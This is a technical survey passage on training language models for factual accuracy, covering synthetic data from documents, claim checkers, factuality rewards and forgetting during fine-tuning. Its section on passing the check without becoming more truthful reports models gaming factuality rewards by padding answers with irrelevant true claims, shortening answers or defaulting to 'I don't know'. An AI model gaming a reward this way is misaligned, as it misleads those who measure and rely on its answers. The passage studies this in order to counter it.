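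**Linking entities.** *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called EntiGraph. The generating model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and explains how they are related. For the lighthouse and the harbor, it might write: "The Skerrow lighthouse and the harbor at Port Lorne share a designer. Ada Renwick planned the harbor first, and the lighthouse opened in 1874." A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the model can produce varied text without having to find new wordings. Some pairs, such as Port Lorne and electricity, have no real connection, and the model may invent one.

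In **Active Reading**, the generating model first proposes ways to study the particular document. For the lighthouse passage, it might suggest making a timeline, writing a tour guide's talk, or comparing the lamp before and after 1931. It then carries out each suggestion in a separate request. The timeline might read: "Before 1874: Ada Renwick plans the harbor at Port Lorne. 1874: The Skerrow lighthouse opens. 1931: The keepers switch from oil to electricity." In a second version, the prompt describes an upcoming test, such as a trivia competition. The model writes questions covering everything in the document, then a study strategy for each kind of question. Models often propose paraphrasing, self-testing and concept maps, so Active Reading partly includes the other methods.

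In some newer pipelines, the generating model also writes out the reasoning that leads to each answer.

### Why linking facts helps

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. These were obscure enough that GPT-4 correctly answered only 51.3% of multiple-choice questions about them from memory, compared with 86.1% when given the text. GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens from these sources, 350 times the original amount. Continued pretraining on this synthetic text raised the closed-book accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

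Training on the original articles made the model worse, and adding more paraphrases raised accuracy only slowly. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the generated text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also had the trained models summarize the articles from memory, to see how often the models made things up. When asked for longer summaries, a model trained on the original articles added false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added many more important true claims and only a few false ones.

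GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so the gains could have come from its general knowledge rather than from the articles. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter generating model. The scores were lower but rose at the same rate, with no sign of leveling off at 334 million tokens, so the stronger model's knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the effect. EntiGraph also raised accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9% on a second, much smaller set of documents, 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses.

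It may seem odd that rearranging facts helps, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose there are V people, places and things, and the source states a link from any one of them to any other with probability p = λ/V, so that each has about λ stated links. A language model trained on the source learns those links and no others. Each round of generation picks a random pair, x and y. If a chain of stated links leads from x to y, the new text states the link from x to y, along with the links from x to everything in between, and the trained model learns these too. If there is no chain, nothing happens. After t rounds, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is approximately

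p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where C is the share of pairs that some chain connects. The missing links fall into groups, numbered k. A fraction μ(k) of them belongs to group k, and each has a chance aₖ of being filled in during one round. With V = 1,000 and λ = 2, for example, the source states about 0.2% of the possible links, but chains connect about 64% of the pairs. A model that only memorizes has a great deal to gain from text that spells out what the source merely implies.

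The formula predicts fast growth at first, then a roughly constant gain per doubling, then a ceiling. It fits the measured scores closely, though a formula with this many adjustable parameters would fit most smooth curves. It also assumes that the generating model never invents a link.

### How Active Reading compares

Lin and colleagues tested their method on 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, the deliberately difficult test on which SimpleQA Verified is based, keeping those with a Wikipedia article among their sources. They also used FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings. Llama 3.1 8B trained on up to 4 billion words generated by each method from the relevant documents. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

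| Training | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Paraphrases, questions and Active Reading | 66.7 | 64.5 | 26.1 |
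| None, but with the documents supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
| None, 70B model with the documents supplied | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

Gains from paraphrases and synthetic questions leveled off as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Lin and colleagues checked how many of the answers to 100 questions each method's text contained. The synthetic questions covered the most, so answer coverage can't explain the difference. Active Reading's texts shared less wording with one another, which fits the biography experiments, but this is a correlation, and the methods differ in other ways too.

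The scores are somewhat inflated because every document in the Wikipedia experiment was included for answering a test question. Lin and colleagues also reported the best of ten versions saved during training, which raises every method's score slightly. The scores don't show whether the model declined to answer the remaining third of the questions or answered them wrongly.

Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on how far ahead Active Reading is. Han and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate the text and found that synthetic questions worked better than Active Reading on the articles that Yang and colleagues had used. The answers to these questions included a short explanation, and training on answers without one gave poor results. Lin and colleagues used answers without explanations, so their comparison may have understated what synthetic questions can do.

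In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven fixed prompts instead of having the model invent strategies. The prompts are for key concepts, a mind map, implications, critical-thinking questions, a case study, a teacher's explanation and a discussion between two readers. On the same set of articles, with the same generating model, SPA scored 57.0% and Active Reading scored 51.8%. On 974 questions about short Wikipedia passages, SPA scored 91.3% and Active Reading 90.3%, a difference of about ten questions, which could be chance.

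Tang and colleagues also trained a separate model on the output of each strategy for five documents. Many of the strategies the generating model proposed helped little, and some left the trained model worse than an untrained one. Five documents is a small sample, but the result suggests that a developer should read the proposed strategies before generating a billion words with them.

The evidence for variety itself has held up better. With the same amount of text, Tang and colleagues got 87.7% using text from all seven prompts and between 79.0% and 85.5% using text from any one prompt. They also tested SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the generating model to write text that raises the trained model's score. SEAL did best when there was little text, but its output became repetitive. With 120 million tokens, it reached 74.2% on the Wikipedia passages, while plain paraphrases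 reached 86.9%.

That last figure is far above the 25.7% for paraphrases in the table. The choice of method probably mattered less for Tang and colleagues because they generated up to 3,200 texts for each short passage and used less obscure questions. A developer with 200 short passages may do well enough with paraphrases, but one with thousands of long articles has more to gain from a better method.

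Han and colleagues got their best results by mixing questions with Active Reading texts. Accuracy leveled off when they trained on either alone, but kept rising with equal amounts of both. In one test, adding questions about unrelated medical documents to the Active Reading texts also helped, though less than adding questions about the articles. This suggests that questions partly teach a model how to recall facts, whatever the facts are about. Allen-Zhu and Li's result from including questions early in training is consistent with this.

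Studies disagree on whether a stronger generating model helps. Lin and colleagues found that the 8B model learned more from text it wrote itself (66.3%) than from text by a 70B model (62.3%). Han and colleagues found the opposite for Active Reading and almost no difference for questions. Since the larger model costs much more to run, it makes sense to try the smaller one first.

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

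The articles that contain the answers to the Wikipedia questions make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues expanded the set to four and then sixteen times its size, accuracy on the same questions fell substantially, although the largest set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. A method that works only on articles known to contain the answers would do little to make a model more truthful in general.

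Two changes to the training restored the accuracy. Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They reasoned that the usual fine-tuning rate was too low for the model to make room for so many facts. But the higher rate also damaged the model's existing abilities, so they mixed in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text.

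They kept the training on the original articles at 5,000 steps and added increasing amounts of other data, half of it from other Wikipedia articles and half ordinary text. As the share from the original articles fell from 80% to 2.5%, accuracy dropped and then recovered to its original level. Before it recovered, the model gave plausible wrong answers. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The model had learned who was connected with the award but not who won it in which year.

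Lin and colleagues don't know why ordinary text helps a model learn facts that the text doesn't contain. It may repair some general ability that recall depends on, or make the weights easier to change. The experiment increased the number of other Wikipedia articles and the total length of training at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of ordinary text.

The researchers then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia. From 6 million articles they generated 1 trillion tokens, an average of almost 170,000 per article. They added 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained Llama 3.1 8B for four passes over the combined data. This came to 8 trillion tokens of training, more than half of what leading open models used for their entire pretraining in 2024.

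The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. That beat Meta's own model with 405 billion parameters (17.1%) and came close to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion (24.9%). Scores on more typical questions rose much less, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA, and the model got worse at arithmetic and programming. Active Reading therefore helps most with obscure facts, where a small model has the most to learn.

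WikiExpert's 23.5% is also far below the 66.3% from the smaller experiment. The tests differ somewhat, since the full SimpleQA includes questions without a Wikipedia source. But WikiExpert also had to learn about a thousand times as many articles, with less generated text for each. Leading models, which are presumably much larger, have since far exceeded these scores.

Developers now rewrite ordinary web pages for pretraining too, and the generating model can be small, which greatly reduces the cost at web scale. Han and colleagues cite extensive experiments by Niklaus and colleagues (2026), in which a 1B model was good enough for rephrasing. They also cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that a 70B model did no better at this than smaller ones. These results agree with Allen-Zhu and Li's early advice that the rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts, because they are already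 in the text.

Yang describes a related method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which writes new documents instead of rewriting old ones. It finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining text, trains a model to write one from the other, and then runs that model over the whole collection. This closed up to 60% of the gap between training on a limited collection and training on unlimited new text. However, the method is meant to improve general prediction. The new documents are not grounded in the originals and can add opinions and anecdotes, so a developer who wants a more truthful model should be wary of using them as a source of facts.

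### When a model could look the fact up

Instead of learning facts in training, a model could look them up through *retrieval*, in which a search system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The last two rows of the table show results with perfect search. With the right documents, the untrained 8B model scored 65.9% on the Wikipedia questions, about the same as after 4 billion words of Active Reading. A 70B model scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, even the 8B model did much better with the documents than any of the trained models did without them.

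Lin and colleagues accept that a substantial gap remains, but more recent work has narrowed it for small collections. On the short Wikipedia passages, Tang and colleagues' model scored 91.3% from memory, against 91.4% for the original model with the passages supplied, but its training text was 4,000 times as long as the passages. Han and colleagues compared their mixed training with retrieval for two models on three sets of documents, and the training did better in five of the six cases.

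These comparisons use small models, which are not very good at using retrieved text. On the articles that Yang and colleagues used, Han and colleagues' Llama model scored 65.3% with retrieval before the training and 68.2% from memory after it. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 86.1% on the same questions when given the full article. Outperforming retrieval with an 8B model therefore falls far short of showing that training outperforms retrieval in general.

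Knowledge in the weights is still useful when a system has to work without a search index or can't tolerate the extra delay and computation of a search for every question. Search also works poorly when it isn't clear from the question what to search for, or when the answer depends on connecting facts from several documents. In one example from Yang and colleagues, their model compared a journalist's article on American dentistry with the same writer's piece on the film *Fight Club*, although no generated text had covered both. This is a single, rather artificial case, but a search for either article alone wouldn't have been enough.

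The strongest argument for this training is that it works well with retrieval. Training a model on a subject apparently helps it use retrieved passages about that subject. When Han and colleagues gave their trained models retrieved passages, accuracy was higher than with retrieval alone in all six cases, by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 60.4% to 62.6%.

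The training can also take little compute for a small collection. Han and colleagues estimate that generating 700 million tokens with a 70B model and training an 8B model on them would take 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. This assumes the chip runs at its theoretical maximum speed, so the real time would be several times longer, but a university group could still do it.

Retrieval remains the better choice for facts that change often or that a reader will want to check. An editor can correct a document in a minute, and the model can use the correction and cite the page in its next answer. Correcting a fact that a model has learned from hundreds of generated examples requires training the model again.

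## Checking generated examples against the reference

A generating model that restates a passage hundreds of times will get some details wrong. The developer knows which passage each example came from, so another model can look for these errors automatically. The usual check has four steps:

1. Split the example into atomic claims, replacing words such as "she" and "it" so that each claim makes sense alone.
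2. Find the text that should support each claim. For a grounded example, this is the passage the generating model worked from. For other text, a search has to find the evidence.
3. Give each claim and its passage to an *entailment checker*, a model that judges whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Use the verdicts to delete claims, rewrite them, or rank whole examples.

Suppose the generating model turns the invented passage about the Skerrow lighthouse into this:

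> After planning the harbor at Port Lorne, Ada Renwick designed the Skerrow lighthouse. Its oil lamp, the brightest on the coast, burned until 1913.

The checker should accept that Renwick designed the lighthouse and that she planned the harbor first. It should reject 1913, since the passage gives 1931. The claim about the lamp's brightness is harder to judge because the passage doesn't mention it. Many checkers treat such claims the same as contradicted ones, which makes sense for grounded examples because the generating model added the detail and nobody has checked whether it is true.

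*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, reports that splitting sentences into separate claims and checking each one made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. Splitting is also hard to repeat exactly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) split the same answers twice and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. But splitting is still useful to a developer who wants to delete or rewrite an error, because it shows which detail is wrong.

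### Training checkers on synthetic errors

*MiniCheck* reports that a biography of 110–150 words contains 26–41 claims, so comparing each claim with five documents takes 130–205 checks. Using a large model for every check is expensive, but training a small one requires many examples of realistic errors. These are slow to collect by hand, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate them.

One method starts from a claim, such as "Renwick planned the harbor before the lighthouse." GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only in combination, perhaps "Renwick finished the harbor plans in 1868" and "She began work on the lighthouse in 1870." It then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that leaves one out. Only the first document supports the claim, but the two are so similar that a checker can't tell them apart by looking for matching words. The other method starts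 from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document, a program removes one sentence at a time from that part, and GPT-4 judges which claims in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The team combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset and trained a model with 770 million parameters. On about 13,000 claims that people had labeled, its *balanced accuracy* was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of supported claims a model accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Checking all the claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

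Newer checkers are better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter checker that also explains its verdicts. A larger model wrote the explanations used for training, and a filter removed examples if the larger model's verdict was wrong, the explanation didn't help, or the example was of little use for other kinds of text, leaving 28,000 of 52,000. The checker averaged 86.4 on 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for a larger version of MiniCheck. Without the filter, it averaged 81.2, despite having almost twice as much training data.

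These scores aren't comparable with the 74.7%, because Si and colleagues used a different measure (macro-F1) and a cleaned version of the tests. Earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original items were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, so even a perfect checker would have lost points. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, and the latest models probably do better.

### What a filter leaves behind

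The simplest way to use the verdicts is to drop every claim that fails. Suppose a generating model has written 10,000 claims and 10% are false, though real error rates vary widely. The checker catches 80% of the 1,000 false claims, which leaves 200. It also wrongly drops 10% of the 9,000 true ones, which leaves 8,100. The developer keeps 8,300 claims, 2.4% of them false.

That is a large improvement on 10%, but more than half of the 1,700 dropped claims were true. A weaker checker that catches 75% of the false claims and drops 25% of the true ones would leave 7,000 claims, 3.6% of them false. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%, about the same as MiniCheck's.

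A human audit by Amatya and colleagues found a similar pattern. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic method that compares claims with web search results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They agreed on just 78% of the claims, so some of these judgments are hard for people too.

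Wrongly rejecting true claims may not matter much if the generating model can write more, but the rejected claims probably aren't a random sample. Checkers have difficulty combining information from several sentences, so they may be more likely to reject text that links distant facts, which is some of the most useful text for training. The false claims that pass are likely to be subtle, such as a year that is off by one, and running the same checker again won't remove many of them.

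Discarding a whole example when one claim fails can remove many accurate examples. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims independently, a completely accurate example with ten claims has only a 35% chance of surviving (0.9¹⁰). For long examples, it makes more sense to cut or rewrite the failed claim. A developer can also filter claims using the trained model's own internal judgment of each one, which requires no reference text.

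### Preferring the more accurate answer

Researchers can also use the verdicts to train a model on its own answers. The model answers the same question several times, the checker scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this with short biographies and answers to medical questions in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Each person's ten biographies form 45 pairs, so this gave up to 13,320 pairs without human labeling. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier project needed about nine minutes per biography.

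The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

−log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here, a is the preferred answer and b is the other. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as a becomes more likely relative to b, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

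Tian and colleagues compared their version of Llama 2 7B with Meta's own chat version. In biographies, 10.5% of their model's claims were false, compared with 25.2% for Meta's, a reduction of 58%. In medical answers, the shares were 21.7% and 36.4%, a reduction of 40%. They also hired people to check answers from an older model before and after the training. For biographies, the human checks and the automatic score both showed a gain of roughly 25 percentage points. For medical answers, the gain was 18 points in the human checks and 27 in the automatic score, so some of the apparent progress came from the scoring.

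The best of ten answers can still be a poor example if all ten are poor, so *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) revises the answers before ranking them. Its checker, FENCE, writes a short critique of each claim. When a claim fails the check, the model being trained labels it true, false or unknown without seeing any documents. If the label is "unknown", the method deletes the claim, because fine-tuning on facts a model has barely learned may make it hallucinate more. Otherwise, the model uses the critique to correct the claim.

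With this training, the share of correct claims in biographies by Llama 3 8B rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. The average biography had 20.4 correct claims instead of 17.8, and 10.8 errors instead of 17.2. Tian and colleagues' method reached only 58.5%, partly because Xie and colleagues ran it with a weaker checker than FENCE. With FENCE, it reached 60.9%. Deleting obscure claims instead of correcting them contributed only about one point, which could be chance in a test covering 100 people. The trained model also refused more often to write about little-known people. The test used the same search tools as the training.

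### Using the check as a reward

Preference pairs usually come from answers that a model wrote before the training began. In reinforcement learning, the checker scores new answers throughout the training, so it has to be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time VeriScore took per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running its steps in parallel. They used this reward:

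F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those that are supported. W is 1 if another model rates the answer higher than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance, with λ and μ setting the weights. Adding 1 to T also discourages very short answers, because one supported claim out of one scores 1/2 on the first part, while fifty out of fifty scores 50/51.

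The table gives averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
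| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only accuracy and detail gave the best results in the first two columns, but Chen and colleagues found that the model had raised both numbers by adding true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered no details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term mostly prevents this but lowers measured accuracy by a few points. Training on preference pairs made with the same checker gave almost the same accuracy (67.8%), but GPT-4o chose the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time.

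Other designs apply the reward at different points. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes rewarding a model for each sentence of its written reasoning that the evidence supports, as well as for its final answer. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, used a reward during pretraining. Their model writes several continuations of a document, and a stronger model compares them with the original text, which is assumed to be accurate. This improved factuality by 36.2% relative to ordinary continued pretraining, although the trained model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

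### Passing the check without becoming more truthful

A model can earn a high score by saying less as well as by padding. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a 10-sentence answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a 30-sentence answer only 21% of the time, so the reward favors shorter answers.

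They trained two small models this way. In the first, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points that a good answer should include fell from 46% to 33%. In the second, the share of supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, while coverage fell from 36% to 16% and the average answer shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6.

Wang and colleagues countered this with a checklist for each question, written by two large models and merged by a third. Required points make up 80% of the checklist score, and optional points count only if the answer includes every required one. Rewarding the checklist alone made the first model write much more and make more errors, with only 10% of answers fully supported. Weighting support at 0.5, the checklist at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1 raised support to 27% and the checklist score to 50%, both higher than the original model's.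 Support rose much less than it had with the strict reward, which suggests that much of the strict reward's apparent success came from the model leaving things out.

A checklist can cause problems if it requires facts the model doesn't know. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a possible remedy, limiting the checklist to correct facts that the original model has already stated.

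*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more lenient reward, which is 1 unless the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. To keep the model from giving that reply to everything, training also penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior, which includes many correct answers. An answer with an invented detail can also earn the full reward if no retrieved document contradicts it, so this design depends heavily on how much the search finds.

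Vague answers are another problem, because a sentence like "Renwick worked on structures near the sea" is hard to get wrong but tells the reader almost nothing. *Core* (2024) warns that obvious or repeated facts can inflate scores, and proposes counting only informative claims that don't repeat one another.

A model could also learn to use wording that the checker favors. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests for this by adding phrases without factual content to a summary, including a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, and measuring whether the score changes. A developer should run a test like this before using a checker as a reward, because reinforcement learning will tend to teach the model to exploit any such weakness. It also helps to use a different checker for the final evaluation and to have people read some of the answers.

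Independent results for these methods are discouraging so far. Amatya and colleagues applied five of them, including Chen and colleagues', to the same version of Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no significant improvement on a common set of tests. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims in biographies because its answers had shrunk to a few words, averaging 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the original model. Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers. The original model padded its biographies about as much, so the training doesn't seem to have caused the padding.

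Amatya and colleagues also used smaller runs than the published ones. They trained each model only once, and for Chen and colleagues' method they used a tenth of the original amount of training. Their results show that the gains are hard to reproduce in small runs, but not that the original gains were false.

They may also be too harsh on one method, FLAME, which ranks a model's answers much as Tian and colleagues did. On 1,000 short questions, the model trained with it gave 32 right answers instead of 34. But it declined to answer more questions, and its wrong answers, calculated from the reported rates, fell from 154 to 117. If that difference is real, the model became more truthful without knowing more.

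### A task that a simple program can check

One way to avoid unreliable checkers is to train on an artificial task where a few lines of code can detect hallucinations. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of random names and asked, for example, for the first five people whose first name starts with E. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. Fewer than 17% of the answers from the two models they tested, Orca and Vicuna, contained only names from the list.

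Their method, SynTra, trains on 100,000 of these problems without changing the model's weights. It adds a short sequence of learned numbers to the *system message*, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Jones and colleagues expected general instructions to carry over to other tasks better than changes to the whole model would. They also mixed in 50,000 ordinary reading questions and trained the model to keep answering these as before, so that it wouldn't pick up habits that suit only lists of names.

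They then tested the models on answering search queries, summarizing meetings and writing clinical reports, using GPT-4 to identify details that the supplied text didn't support. With the tuned system message, Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3%. Most of the gain came from clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Fine-tuning all of Orca's weights on the same data raised the average to 31.5%, even though it had reduced hallucination on the lists of names. All three tasks supply the relevant text, so they measure faithfulness to that text rather than closed-book knowledge.

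The results for Vicuna were different. Its rate fell from 35.9% to 33.4% with the tuned system message and to 33.7% with full fine-tuning, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Leaving out the reading questions had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 48.3% with the tuned system message and to 58.2% with full fine-tuning.

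## Training on facts the model does not already know

Checking training examples against a reference makes them more accurate, but training on accurate examples doesn't always make a model more truthful. When developers fine-tune a model on true answers it couldn't have given before, it may start to answer some questions incorrectly that it used to get right.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

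To study this, researchers first have to find out what a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used questions generated from Wikidata and a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They put each question to the model ten times, with four different sample questions and answers in front of it each time. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random from its predictions. The resulting 170 answers put each fact into one of four categories:

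| Category | Most probable answer | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random draws are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither is any random draw | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

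Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing these from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and its test accuracy had fallen, most of all where the share of unknown facts was high. A simple equation fits the results well:

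accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

Learning a whole set of known facts raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and learning a whole set of unknown facts lowers it by about 8. The effect was in the same direction but smaller for kinds of question that the training data didn't include. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at identifying who founded a company.

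Accuracy fell more on well-known facts than it did overall. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data.

Training on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% versus 40.5%), mainly because the model got better at other maybe-known questions. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they have trouble recalling. Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts seems to train the model to recall facts it already stores.

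### Forgetting, and a way to limit it

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a kind of forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on highly known facts they had held back.

In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned how to answer this kind of question and got 93% of the held-back facts right. It then learned about 95% of the unknown facts, and its score on the held-back facts fell to 78%. A model trained on only the known facts scored 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

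Their remedy is *self-distillation*, which lets the model learn new answers while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on all 16,000 facts, and the quantity to minimize is

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the correct next word becomes more probable. For an example with n words, the other term is

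L_distill = (τ²/n) × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ qⱼ)

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities that the teacher and the model in training give to each possible word at position j. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w)) over all words w. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the model gives little probability to words that the teacher considers likely. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which puts more weight on the likeliest words, and set λ to 1.

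The two terms conflict on a new fact because the teacher hasn't learned the answer. The model still learned 93% of the new facts and kept 91% of the held-back ones, about 2 points below the peak instead of 15. Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the predictions, but these kept only 80–83% of the held-back facts.

If a developer wants to teach only a format or style, it may be enough to stop the model from learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention layers, which carry information between words. The model then learned 1% of the unknown facts and scored 93% on the held-back ones. They report in an appendix that this was too permissive for larger models, where they had to update only a single part of those layers.

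Self-distillation carried over to larger models more easily. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the held-back score to 85–86%, while self-distillation kept it at about 95%. Scores fell further on facts that these models only maybe knew, dropping 18–19 points under ordinary fine-tuning. Tests on well-known facts therefore underestimate how much a model loses.

The loss was smaller with more typical fine-tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and tested it on 229 facts. The model scored 82% before training, 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about six. Kaplan and colleagues report a larger fall of 7.4 points because they measure from the highest score that any of their models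 reached during training.

### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The behavioral explanation is that every training example rewards answering, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The capacity explanation is that the model has limited room, so new facts push out old ones. The interference explanation is that learning a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents similarly.

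To separate these, they taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names recombined from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the questions had the same wording, the answers were real countries, and the model learned all the new facts. With a million new facts, the model's score on real places it had known fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers.

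A follow-up with 10,000 facts replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters. Forgetting fell from 10.3 points for the intact names to 7.2 with one random piece, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers. The more random the name, the further the untuned model's internal representation of it was from those of real city names.

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a list of numbers for the subject, k, to another for the answer, u. Learning that subject j has answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by roughly

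η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answers the model currently expects, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how much two lists point in the same direction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Training the model on the claim that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. An identifier like Loc_fcfb46ee overlaps much less with Milan, so training on it barely changes where the model places Milan.

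After M new facts, the chance of forgetting an old one increases with

η × √(M × r²/d) / m

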